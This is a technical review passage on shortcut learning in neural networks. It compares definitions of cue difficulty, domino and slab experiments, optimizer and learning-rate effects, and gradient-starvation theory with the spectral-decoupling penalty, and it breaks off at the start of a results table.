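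| A cue is easier if | Used by | Depends on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer linear pieces separate the classes | Shah and colleagues | No |
| A polynomial of lower degree separates the classes | Sreekumar and Boddeti | No |
| A less complex network can extract it (linear or XOR) | Hermann and Lampinen | Only on the general type |
| A linear decoder reads it better before training | Hermann and Lampinen | Yes, and on its initial weights |
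| A trained network needs fewer layers to classify by it | Murali and colleagues | Yes |
| A network learns it in fewer training steps | Qiu and colleagues | Yes, and on the training method |

Linear pieces and polynomial degree rank slabs in the same order. A k-slab coordinate needs k − 1 thresholds, and a polynomial needs degree k − 1 to change sign at each of them. With two coordinates, however, the definitions can disagree. If a circle separates the classes, a polynomial of degree 2 is enough, but a boundary made of straight pieces would need infinitely many to match the circle exactly. A V-shaped boundary has only two straight pieces, yet no polynomial matches it exactly.

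Neither definition reliably predicts how quickly a network will learn. The longest product in Qiu and colleagues' parity functions can have the same number of factors as the longest product in their staircase functions, yet as that number grows, parities take much longer to learn than staircases.

The definitions also disagree about scale. If every value of a linear cue is divided by 64, one threshold still separates the classes and the polynomial still has degree 1. But the gradient on a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a network trained in the usual way will learn the smaller cue more slowly. The cue is therefore harder when difficulty is measured in training steps, but as easy as before by the first three definitions in the table.

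Which cue is easier can also depend on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task of sorting digits into odd and even, in which each image has a white patch in the bottom left corner if the digit is even and the bottom right if it is odd. A fully connected network learns to use the patch and fails when the patch's position is random. A Deep Sets network cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results without regard to their location, so it cannot tell the two corners apart and the patch does no harm. No definition of difficulty based on the data alone can rank the two cues correctly for both networks.

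How strongly a network represents a cue after training is not a good measure of the cue's difficulty either. Lampinen and colleagues found that this strength also depends on how common the cue is in the data and on its position in a sequence of outputs, even when the network has learned every cue.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested looking for a pattern in decodability before training, which they had seen in Hermann and Lampinen's work. This approach applies to images, and nobody has to decide beforehand which cue is simpler. The pattern also comes from data in which shape, texture and color belong to the same object, so the preference for color over shape cannot be due to one cue being in the upper half of the image and the other in the lower.

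### Replacing one half of a domino

Murali and colleagues kept the lower half of their dominoes the same and put either a harder or an easier cue above it. They called the lower half the core feature and the upper half the spurious one, but both matched the label perfectly in training. They trained a ResNet-18 four times on each combination, then blacked out the upper half to measure core-only accuracy. On ordinary images, average accuracy was about 99% or higher for every combination.

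| Upper half | Lower half | Mean prediction depth (upper, lower) | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane or automobile | Coat or dress | 6.8, 3.9 | 98.95% |
| Digit 0 or 1 | Coat or dress | 2.2, 3.9 | 50.75% |
| Airplane or automobile | One of two Japanese characters | 6.8, 5.0 | 98.30% |
| Digit 0 or 1 | One of two Japanese characters | 2.2, 5.0 | 50.48% |
| Airplane or automobile | Digit 0 or 1 | 6.8, 2.2 | 99.50% |
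| Japanese character, with a white patch for one class | Digit 0 or 1 | 1.1, 2.2 | 68.78% |

The network used the clothing almost perfectly when it appeared below a photograph, but core-only accuracy fell to chance when the clothing appeared below a digit. The clothing images were the same in both cases, so their properties cannot explain the difference.

These results also rule out some of the other explanations for the original dominoes. In the fifth row, the photograph is in the upper half and the digit in the lower half, and the network still uses the digit, so it isn't just using whatever is on top. The fourth row pairs two kinds of handwritten characters, both small grayscale images of the same size, so differences in color or background can hardly explain why the network uses the digit there. The main remaining explanation is that the Japanese characters are harder to tell apart, as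 their greater prediction depth indicates.

The scores of about 50% show that the digit dominated the network's answers, but not that the network ignored the lower half. A network that treats the black area as a 1 could get the same score while giving the lower half some weight. The scores above 98% do not have this ambiguity.

In the last row, the easier cue was in the upper half, but core-only accuracy was 69% instead of 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the two cues being close in difficulty, so that the random initial weights determine which one the network learns. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The difference in depth is 1.1 layers in this row and 1.7 in the second row, where the network clearly relied on the digit. The test itself may also have contributed. Only one class has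 the patch, so a black upper half looks like a normal image without the patch. A network that responds to the patch when it is present might use the digit when it is missing.

MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10 by one measure, prediction depth, with a mean of 2.2 compared with 6.8. Murali and colleagues also ranked the image collections by how uncertain a group of linear models was about the class, and MNIST was again easier. The depths are only a rough guide to the difficulty of each half of a domino, because they seem to come from a VGG16 trained on all ten classes of each collection, while the domino experiments train a ResNet-18 on only two.

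### Changing only the complexity of the core cue

Murali and colleagues changed one half of the image at a time, but replacing a photograph with a digit still changes contrast and color along with difficulty. Sreekumar and Boddeti changed the complexity of one cue within a single kind of data. Each example in their WINDMILL dataset is a point in the plane with two binary properties, A and B, and the network has to predict A. In most of the training data, B depends on A, so the network can use B as a spurious cue. In the rest, B is independent of A. B has a simpler boundary than A, and one parameter controls how complex A's boundary is.

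Sreekumar and Boddeti measured reliance on B by comparing accuracy on test points where B depends on A with accuracy on points where it does not. For a network of fixed size, the drop in accuracy grew as the boundary for A became more complex, as expected if difficulty matters. The test does not require assuming that one image collection is harder than another.

They also tested data called CIRCLES, in which a straight line separates the classes for both properties. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these data hardly relied on B until B depended on A in about 99% of the training examples. A strong correlation was therefore not enough to make the networks use the spurious cue when the core cue was just as simple.

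Larger networks relied less on the spurious cue when the boundary for A was complex but learnable. When the circles overlapped, so that no rule based on A's core cue could classify every point, larger networks relied on the spurious cue more, especially if few training examples had independent properties. A larger network can learn a more complicated rule, but it can also fit more of the training examples that rules based on the core cue misclassify.

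### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues went further and made predictivity and availability two separate settings. They start with two numbers for each example, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the core cue. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centered on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number then indicates the class with a probability, the predictivity ρ, that depends only on μ:

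μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

They then turn the two numbers into an input with 100 coordinates:

x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c

Here, w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c set the scale of each cue and do not affect its predictivity. If α_s/α_c is 64, the shortcut is 64 times as large in the input as the core cue, but a classifier can cancel this by giving the shortcut a weight 64 times smaller.

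Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information. If the predictivity is 0.90 for the core cue (z_c) and 0.85 for the shortcut (z_s), the best classifier gives z_s about 0.4 times as much weight as z_c and reaches 90.7% accuracy, compared with 90% for the core cue alone. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, the best classifier would ignore it.

Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much more a network uses the shortcut than the best classifier does. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculate

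reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

where n is the number of combinations and ŷ is the answer, which has to be coded as 1 or 0 to give the range they state. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core cue, and 0 for one that uses both equally. In the example above, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, so a network that used both cues equally would have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias means that the network uses the shortcut too much, but not necessarily more than the core cue.

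### What increases the bias

The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 units and 3,200 training examples. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, the network relied more on it even though it was less predictive than the other cue. Results were similar when the correlation between the cues was changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

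Both cues are linear here, so they are equally simple by the first three definitions in the table. A network can therefore neglect a predictive cue just because the other cue is larger. This does not undermine the slab results, because a scale ratio of 1.4 is small next to the ratios of 32 and 64 that Hermann and colleagues used in their later tests. But a preference for one cue is not, by itself, evidence of a preference for simple rules.

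When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core cue and had a predictivity of 0.85, the bias increased with the number of layers. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks were more robust on WINDMILL, but the core cue there allowed perfect accuracy, while here it is right only 90% of the time. The overlapping circles are a closer comparison, and larger networks did worse on those too.

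**Nonlinearity.** Networks with linear units had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a clear bias. Hermann and colleagues also derived this contrast mathematically for data with very little spread within each class. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* questions the assumption of small spread and finds that linear networks also favor shortcuts when the spread is larger. The findings are compatible because the later analysis describes the best linear fit to the data, whereas Hermann and colleagues count as bias only reliance beyond that of the best classifier.

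Hermann and colleagues also tested nesting, which makes a cue harder to extract without changing its scale or predictivity. They passed the cue through a random network of one or more layers before adding it to the input. Networks preferred the cue that had not gone through the random network. Of their manipulations, nesting is the closest to the difference between a linear coordinate and a slab, but they averaged only three runs per setting, compared with ten for scale.

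**Area in an image.** They also drew each example as a circle and a square at random positions on a blank image. The circle's color was the shortcut cue, and the square's color was the core cue. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew from one to five times that of the square. At four times the area, the network was biased toward the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

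*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports a similar effect for a patch added to the corner of MNIST images. Availability, measured by how well the patch matched the patterns the network learns fastest, increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

In the dominoes, networks rely more on the digit than on the photograph, even though the photograph fills its half of the image and the digit is only thin strokes on a blank background. Other properties of the digit must therefore matter more than area.

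## Do the optimizer and the learning rate change the answer?

A network's preference for the digit over the photograph might come from the images or from its training. Two training choices that could matter are the optimizer, which is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. In 2020, Shah and colleagues found no setting that made their networks use the hard cues. In later experiments, both choices had large effects, mostly on data in which the easy cue is sometimes wrong.

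### Optimizers and penalties on slab data

Shah and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MS-(5,7) and on LMS-7, which has one linear coordinate and many 7-slabs. They used three optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the similar RMSProp, each with four activation functions. In all 24 combinations of dataset, optimizer and activation function, the AUC fell to chance (between 0.495 and 0.502) when they randomized the easy coordinate.

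Regularization made no difference on LMS-7 either. The AUC stayed at 0.50 with dropout of 5% or 10% and with a weak or strong penalty on large weights. It hardly changed when the initial weights were ten times smaller or larger than usual.

The easy cue was always right in these tests. On noisy LMS-7, where the easy cue is sometimes wrong, Shah and colleagues used only SGD, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3. They left out stronger weight penalties because these stopped the networks from memorizing the difficult examples. With those penalties, accuracy stayed at 95% in both training and testing, so the networks did not use the slabs even when they could not memorize those examples. Memorization is therefore probably not the only obstacle, although a strong penalty may also make the slabs harder to learn.

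### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with only 5-slabs and too few examples to learn them well. Single networks reached about 75% accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%, because different networks had picked different slabs. They then used a version of noisy LMS-7 in which half of the examples fall in the linear coordinate's uninformative strip. Single networks and an ensemble of ten both reached 75%, because all the networks had used the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples.

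Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, should favor a network that uses many cues. Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on data with ten 5-slab coordinates and ten 7-slab coordinates, which have wider gaps between their bands. A classifier that uses only the 5-slabs can withstand changes of size up to 0.30, while one that uses all twenty coordinates can withstand changes up to 0.62. Training against changes larger than 0.30 should therefore force a network to use the 7-slabs, the harder cue.

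With adversarial training, networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 using only the 5-slabs. At 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. None of these networks used the 7-slabs, but the failures at 0.30 and above don't show a preference for the easy cue, because those networks had learned neither cue.

The result for dominoes is harder to interpret. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to 98% or 99%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. But their table lists accuracy of about 50% with randomized photographs, which would mean that the networks relied entirely on the photographs. The column is probably mislabeled and refers to randomized digits. The attack could also change each pixel value by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to obscure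 much of a photograph but not a white stroke on black, so this training may have favored the digit.

### Adam and SGD on dominoes

*The Rich and the Simple* compares Adam and SGD on dominoes in which the digit matches the label in 95% or 99% of the training images. The ResNet-18 results at 95% already showed an advantage for Adam. The table adds the 99% case and a deeper network, ResNet-34. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy for SGD, then Adam.

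| Network and correlation | Ordinary test images | Upper half black | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.8%, 14.2% | 1.7%, 20.6% | 71.0%, 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 0.4% | 60.4%, 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.2%, 9.6% | 0.0%, 18.3% | 59.3%, 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.2%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 3.3% | 47.6%, 69.1% |

At 99%, Adam no longer improves the networks' answers, but a decoder still scores 11 to 22 percentage points higher on the Adam networks than on the SGD networks. The ResNet-18 trained with SGD scores about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues' control, which was never trained on vehicle images (61.4%), so there is no sign that the SGD network learned anything about vehicles. The Adam network scores 10 points above that control. Adam reduced suppression at 95%, but even there it was far from removing it, since the networks still misclassified most images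 in the worst group.

These experiments used a single learning rate for each optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, so part of the gap may come from a poor learning rate for SGD. A test on staircase data is fairer in this respect because the researchers tried several learning rates for each optimizer and kept the best. The core feature had degree 8, and a spurious feature of degree 1 matched the label 90% of the time. After the last layer was retrained, the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. With initial weights ten times smaller, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, so the size of Adam's advantage after tuning depends heavily on the initial weights.

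### Why Adam might help

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight whose gradient is a hundred times smaller changes a hundred times more slowly. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so both weights change by about the same amount at each step. Without any averaging over past steps, each Adam update depends only on the sign of the gradient.

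*The Rich and the Simple* proves that using only the sign of the gradient in each update changes the outcome on data resembling a blurred version of LSN, the simplified slab data. The negative examples form one cluster, and the positive examples form two, above and below the axis of the first coordinate. Gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with the first coordinate, and the decision boundary is a straight line. With sign-only updates, the units that favor the positive class split between its two clusters, and the boundary bends around the negative cluster.

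In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the contributions to the slab weight's gradient almost cancel. An optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign turns the small remainder into a full step. The new proof assumes unlimited data, so sampling error never reverses that sign. It also uses a linear loss, so every example has equal weight in the gradient throughout training. Gradient descent therefore neglects the second coordinate here even though the examples keep contributing to the gradient.

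Adam's practical benefit on such data was small because a straight boundary was already nearly right. Its test accuracy was about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher in simulations with finite and unlimited data.

The argument also depends on each cue having its own input. Shah and colleagues rotated their slab data, so Adam's per-weight step sizes cannot single out a slab. This may be one reason Adam made no difference in their experiments. Training with Adam on unrotated slabs would test this.

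### Learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with SGD at a range of learning rates, stopping each run once the network classified every training example correctly. They used parity data, dominoes with all ten classes, and a new dataset called Double MNIST. Each Double MNIST image contains two digits side by side. The left digit defines the label, and the right digit is brighter and usually matches the label.

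Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on test data in which the two cues are unrelated.

| Data | Network | Training examples in which the cues conflict | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 10% | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Ten-class dominoes | ResNet-18 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Ten-class dominoes | ResNet-50 | 10% | 23.3% | 34.4% |
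| Ten-class dominoes | Fully connected | 25% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Double MNIST | Fully connected | 2.5% | 69.3% | 72.5% |

On Double MNIST, where both cues are handwritten digits that differ mainly in brightness, a ResNet-50 failed on most images at some learning rates and classified nearly all of them correctly at others. Changing the learning rate helped less on dominoes, where the cues differ much more in difficulty. The best ResNet-18 there reached 47.5%, compared with about 90% for the one that Tsoy and Konstantinov trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Fully connected networks gained little on either dataset. On dominoes, though, Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate of these networks only tenfold, compared with 250-fold for ResNet-18, so they may have missed a larger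 effect.

*The Rich and the Simple* used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tried with ResNet-18 on dominoes. The two settings are hard to compare exactly because *The Rich and the Simple* used batches of 32 examples instead of 100, but a learning rate that low could account for some of the difference between SGD and Adam. The learning rate also mattered with other optimizers. On colored digits, a ResNet-50 trained with PSGD, an optimizer that rescales gradients using the curvature of the loss, scored from 24% to 93% depending on the learning rate.

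Varying other settings worked almost as well as varying the learning rate. For ResNet-18 on the ten-class dominoes, the best accuracy was 47.5% from varying the learning rate, 47.1% from varying a penalty on squared weights, 46.4% from varying momentum, and 46.2% from varying batch size. Some of this agreement is expected, because smaller batches and more momentum have much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Large learning rates were not always the most accurate, but Barsbey and colleagues favor them because they also produced networks that kept their accuracy after pruning.

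### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose that a network first learns the easy cue, and large steps then make its weights and logits grow quickly. The network becomes very confident, including on examples where the easy cue is wrong. Those examples then have a very high loss and dominate the gradient.

Suppose the easy cue is right in 90% of examples and the network uses nothing else. At a logit of 2.2, the examples where the cue is right and those where it is wrong pull equally hard on its weight, in opposite directions. If large steps carry the logit to 6, the first group hardly pulls at all and the second supplies about 98% of the total, which puts strong pressure on the network to rely less on the easy cue.

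In this example, the pull toward the hard cue falls from 0.18 at a logit of 2.2 to about 0.10 at a logit of 6, by the same reasoning that gave the factor 2λ(1 − λ). Large learning rates would therefore help mainly by disrupting the network's use of the easy cue. Barsbey and colleagues saw signs of this in a fully connected network trained on colored digits, where units relied increasingly on color until a single large update reversed the trend.

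Their other evidence is that networks did better on the unbiased test data if the conflicting examples had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This is a correlation, and the learning rate could affect both the share and the test performance without one causing the other. The timing fits the explanation, because large steps seem to matter most early on. On colored digits, the pattern was similar when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps.

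### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits each update into separate directions and makes them all about the same size, regardless of their strength in the gradient. The network can then learn a cue with a weak gradient as fast as one with a strong gradient.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares SGD, Adam and two optimizers that work on whole matrices, Muon and Shampoo, on dominoes with a ResNet-34. Muon had the best worst-group accuracy. A decoder could also read the photograph much better from networks trained with Muon, Shampoo or Adam than from those trained with SGD.

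Equal treatment helps only if researchers want the network to use the neglected cue. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a different place for each of the ten digits. Both the digit and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. They then moved the pixel to another digit's position, so that the two cues conflicted. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite.

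When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that SGD's preference for the stronger cue helps a network when the spurious cue is weak and hurts it when that cue is strong. They compared each network's highest accuracy at any point in training, so benefiting from the difference would require knowing when to stop training.

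### Why the results differ

No training example contradicted the easy cue in Shah and colleagues' optimizer tests, so a network that relied on it could not make the confident mistakes that Barsbey and colleagues describe. This would explain why penalizing large weights helped on the ten-class dominoes but not on LMS-7.

But the optimizer can matter even when the correlation is perfect, as the experiment with the bright pixel shows. *The Rich and the Simple* gives another example, in which zeros have a small red patch in the corner, while ones and twos have a green one. When the researchers swapped the colors in the test images, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% correctly and one trained with Adam 86%. Both networks made considerable use of the digits, which suggests the cues were fairly close in difficulty. Changing the optimizer may have a visible effect only when the network is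 already near the point of using either cue.

The choice of measure also matters. Shah and colleagues did not use a decoder, so Adam could have increased the information their networks contained about the hard cues without affecting their results, as it did on dominoes with a 99% correlation.

Noisy LMS-7 does not fit the explanation based on correlation, because its easy cue is imperfect and the networks still did not use the slabs under any of 180 combinations of settings. The reason may be that the difficult examples lie within 0.1 of the linear coordinate's threshold, so a network that uses this coordinate is unsure about them instead of confidently wrong. Researchers could test this by placing 5% of the examples well inside the wrong class's range. The linear coordinate would still be right 95% of the time, but a network that used it would be confidently wrong on the other 5%, and a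 large learning rate should then make the networks more likely to use the slabs.

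## Do the results show that gradient starvation is the cause?

A shortage of gradient would explain why networks neglect the hard cue, but so would several other mechanisms. A classifier with two weights shows how these mechanisms differ and why its final weights aren't enough to tell which one caused the neglect.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose a linear classifier receives two cues that both always indicate the correct class. The easy cue is 3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the hard cue is 1 and −1, respectively. The hard cue is harder only in that a classifier trained on it alone learns more slowly. The classifier multiplies the cues by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results to get the logit. An example's margin is its logit times its label (1 or −1), so the margin is positive when the classifier is right. Here every example has the same margin, m = 3w₁ + w₂.

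Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is cross-entropy, also called logistic loss when there are two classes, and equals log(1 + e^(−m)). Each example pulls with strength 1/(1 + e^m), and each weight grows at a rate equal to the pull times the size of its cue:

dw₁/dt = 3/(1 + e^m)

dw₂/dt = 1/(1 + e^m)

The margin therefore grows at 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 times the pull, which gives

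m + e^m − 1 = 10t

The margin reaches 5 at t ≈ 15.2, when w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5, so the easy cue supplies 4.5 of the margin and the hard cue 0.5. A classifier that receives only the hard cue follows m + e^m − 1 = t instead, and its margin at that time is about 2.6.

| Time | Hard cue's contribution with both cues present | Hard cue's contribution when trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
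| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 15.2 | 0.50 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

This is gradient starvation in its simplest form. At first, the hard cue's weight grows almost as fast as it would without the easy cue. Once the easy cue fits the examples, each example's pull on that weight shrinks. At time 15.2, the pull is 0.007, compared with 0.07 when the hard cue is alone.

But the hard cue supplies only a tenth of the margin from the start of training, before the gradient has shrunk. The easy cue's weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so its contribution is nine times as large throughout. Starvation explains why the hard cue contributes less than it would if it were the only cue, but not why it contributes less than the easy cue.

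### Other routes to the same weights

The result is similar with squared loss, (1 − m)²/2, which trains the classifier to give every example a margin of 1. The weights end at 0.3 and 0.1, so the hard cue again supplies a tenth of the output, though it would supply all of the output if it were the only cue. The pull is now 1 − m, which also vanishes once the classifier fits the examples. In this example, starvation would occur with squared loss too, although *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that networks trained with squared loss are more robust because they do not suffer from it.

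The same weights, 0.3 and 0.1, can be derived without considering training. They are the weights of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any linear classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of this solution. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this tendency causes networks to rely on spurious features.

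All of these explanations predict weights in a 3 to 1 ratio, so we cannot distinguish them by the final weights. The time course is more informative, and the explanations also predict different results when researchers change the loss.

| Explanation | Why the hard cue stays weak | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | The easy cue fits the examples, and their pulls shrink | The hard cue keeps the pace it has alone until the easy cue fits most examples |
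| Early gradient signal | The easy cue gets a larger or more consistent gradient at the start and takes over the hidden units | The hard cue falls behind even while the examples pull at full strength |
| Margin maximization | Small weights on a large cue are enough to fit the data | Neglect persists after very long training, but not under a loss that rewards equal margins |
| Kernel spectrum | The network's structure makes some patterns easier to learn than others | Calculations on the untrained network predict the preference, with squared loss too |

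### What the theory of starvation proves

The theorem that introduced gradient starvation does not separate the effect of a gradient shortage from the effect of how often each feature appears. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived their 72% limit on confidence in the rare feature by proving that the network's weight on it stays below r times its weight on the frequent feature, where r is the share of examples that contain the rare one. If every example's gradient stayed the same size throughout training, the rare feature would receive a share r of the updates, and its weight would be r times the other. The 72% therefore comes from the features' frequencies. Shrinking gradients reduce the confidence further, by an amount the theorem does not give.

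*Gradient Starvation* replaces frequency with a more general theory. It treats a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training, so that its outputs are nearly linear in the weights. The researchers form a matrix Φ with a row for each example and a column for each weight. Each entry, called a tangent feature, is the change in that example's logit when that weight moves slightly. They multiply each row by the example's label and split the matrix with a singular value decomposition:

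YΦ = U S Vᵀ

where Y is a diagonal matrix of the labels. The theory then defines its terms as follows:

- A **feature** is a row of Vᵀ, which is a direction in the space of the network's weights.
- Its **strength** is the matching singular value sⱼ in S, which measures how much a step in that direction changes the outputs on the training set.
- A column of U lists how much of the feature each example contains. An entry is positive if the feature supports the example's label.
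- The **response** zⱼ is the part of the network's output that comes from that feature, z = UᵀYŷ, where ŷ is the list of logits.

Feature i starves feature j if the final response to j falls when i becomes stronger (dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0). This definition compares final responses across different training runs and does not refer to how the gradient changes during a run.

Hermann and colleagues noted that strength mixes predictivity with availability. A feature can be strong because it is large in each example or because it is present in many, and a theorem about strength cannot show which of these matters. But agreement with the label appears in U and does not affect strength, since multiplying a row by −1 leaves the singular values unchanged.

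These features also cannot separately represent two cues that are both always right. The columns of U are orthogonal, so the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero, which is impossible if both columns are positive for every example. In the classifier with two weights, the decomposition gives a single feature that combines both cues in the ratio 3 to 1. The digit and the vehicle in the original dominoes both support the label in every image, so they cannot be two separate features either, and the theory does not predict whether one starves the other.

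The main result, Theorem 2, concerns two features with unequal strengths, and shows that making the stronger one stronger still reduces the final response to the weaker one. It makes several assumptions:

- The network is in the nearly linear regime, has two classes to tell apart, and trains with cross-entropy and a small penalty on its weights.
- There are in effect two examples, or two blocks of them. Each consists almost entirely of one feature, with a small amount δ of the other.
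- The stronger feature supports both labels, while the weaker one slightly opposes the label of the example that mainly contains the other.
- The formulas are approximations for small δ and for examples that the network already fits well.

To first order, the effect is proportional to δ, so it disappears if the examples share no features. The researchers also tried heavier mixing, with each example containing the two features in proportions of 0.8 and 0.6. They held one feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6. The response to the strengthened feature rose and the response to the other fell, as the theorem predicts.

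The proof follows one variable per example, α, which equals the example's pull at the end of training. The equations for α do not describe how real training proceeds, and the researchers point out that only the end point is guaranteed to match. The theory therefore does not predict the time course that would distinguish starvation from the other explanations.

### Why a penalty on the logits separates the features

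The theory did lead to an intervention. *Gradient Starvation* replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared logits, a method it calls spectral decoupling. The loss for each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2)m²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. If starvation causes suppression and the penalty prevents starvation, then a network trained with the penalty should use the neglected cue.

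The argument compares the two penalties at the end of training. With a penalty of strength c on the weights, the examples' margins are

margins = (1/c) · U S² Uᵀ α

The matrix U S² Uᵀ links every example to the others that share its features, and strong features create the strongest links. An example's margin can therefore grow when training on other examples strengthens a feature they share.

The logits are linear in the weights, so penalizing them amounts to penalizing movement along each feature in proportion to sⱼ². Strong features pay the most. This adds a factor S⁻² to the solution, which cancels S²:

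margins = (1/c) · U S² S⁻² Uᵀ α = α/c

Each example's margin now depends only on its own pull, not on the strengths. The pull is 1/(1 + e^m), so every example ends at the margin m that solves 1/(1 + e^m) = cm. For c = 0.01, that margin is about 3.4, or 97% confidence. The strengths cancel even if δ is not small, but only if the network is flexible enough to set each training example's logit separately.

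The researchers also give a more intuitive reason. A network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a cue it already uses or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in the old cue also raises the logits of examples that the network already fits, which increases the penalty.

The penalty does not help the classifier with two weights, however. It multiplies both growth rates by the same factor, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. With c = 0.01, the margin stops at 3.4, of which the hard cue supplies 0.34. This is less than the hard cue would have supplied without the penalty, because both weights stop growing sooner. The penalty can raise the hard cue's share only if the easy cue works better for some examples than for others.

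### Results with the penalty

**Two moons.** The first test trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and Adam did not change this, but the logit penalty restored a curved boundary, which was farther from the points.

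They also trained on the two-class colored digits, with both training environments combined. The table compares ordinary training, training with the penalty, and invariant risk minimization, which requires the environment label for each image.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Logit penalty | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 91.1% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Test accuracy, color reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | 67.1% |
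| Accuracy on colored images without digits | 9.4% | 9.4% | 49.6% |

The last row shows that the network trained with the penalty still followed color when there was no digit. It was almost always wrong in that case, but much less confident than the ordinary network. When a digit was present, the digit usually determined the answer. The researchers conclude that the penalty lets the network learn the digit in addition to color.

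Starvation alone does not explain this result. A network that always followed color would score about 85% in training. The penalized network scored 70%, so besides adding the missing cue, the penalty made the network favor the digit over color, even though favoring color minimizes training errors. The researchers also chose the settings by accuracy on the test images, where color is usually wrong, so this choice favored settings that make the network follow the digit. They turned the penalty on after 450 of 2,000 steps. They note that ordinary overfitting begins at about that step, so it might be possible to choose when to start the penalty without the test images.

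The task in CelebA, a dataset of face images, was to separate blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 40.35%. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

The modified penalty pulls the logits toward a target value instead of zero. Each class had its own target and penalty strength, and the researchers tuned all four values for worst-group accuracy. One class was more than five times as common as the other. Some of the gain may therefore come from treating the classes differently rather than from reducing gradient starvation.

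Better tuning of ordinary training also closes much of the gap. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method. They also tested the penalty on Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. They chose the settings either with group labels for the validation data or with none at all. Each figure is a worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs.

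| Training | Group labels for choosing settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
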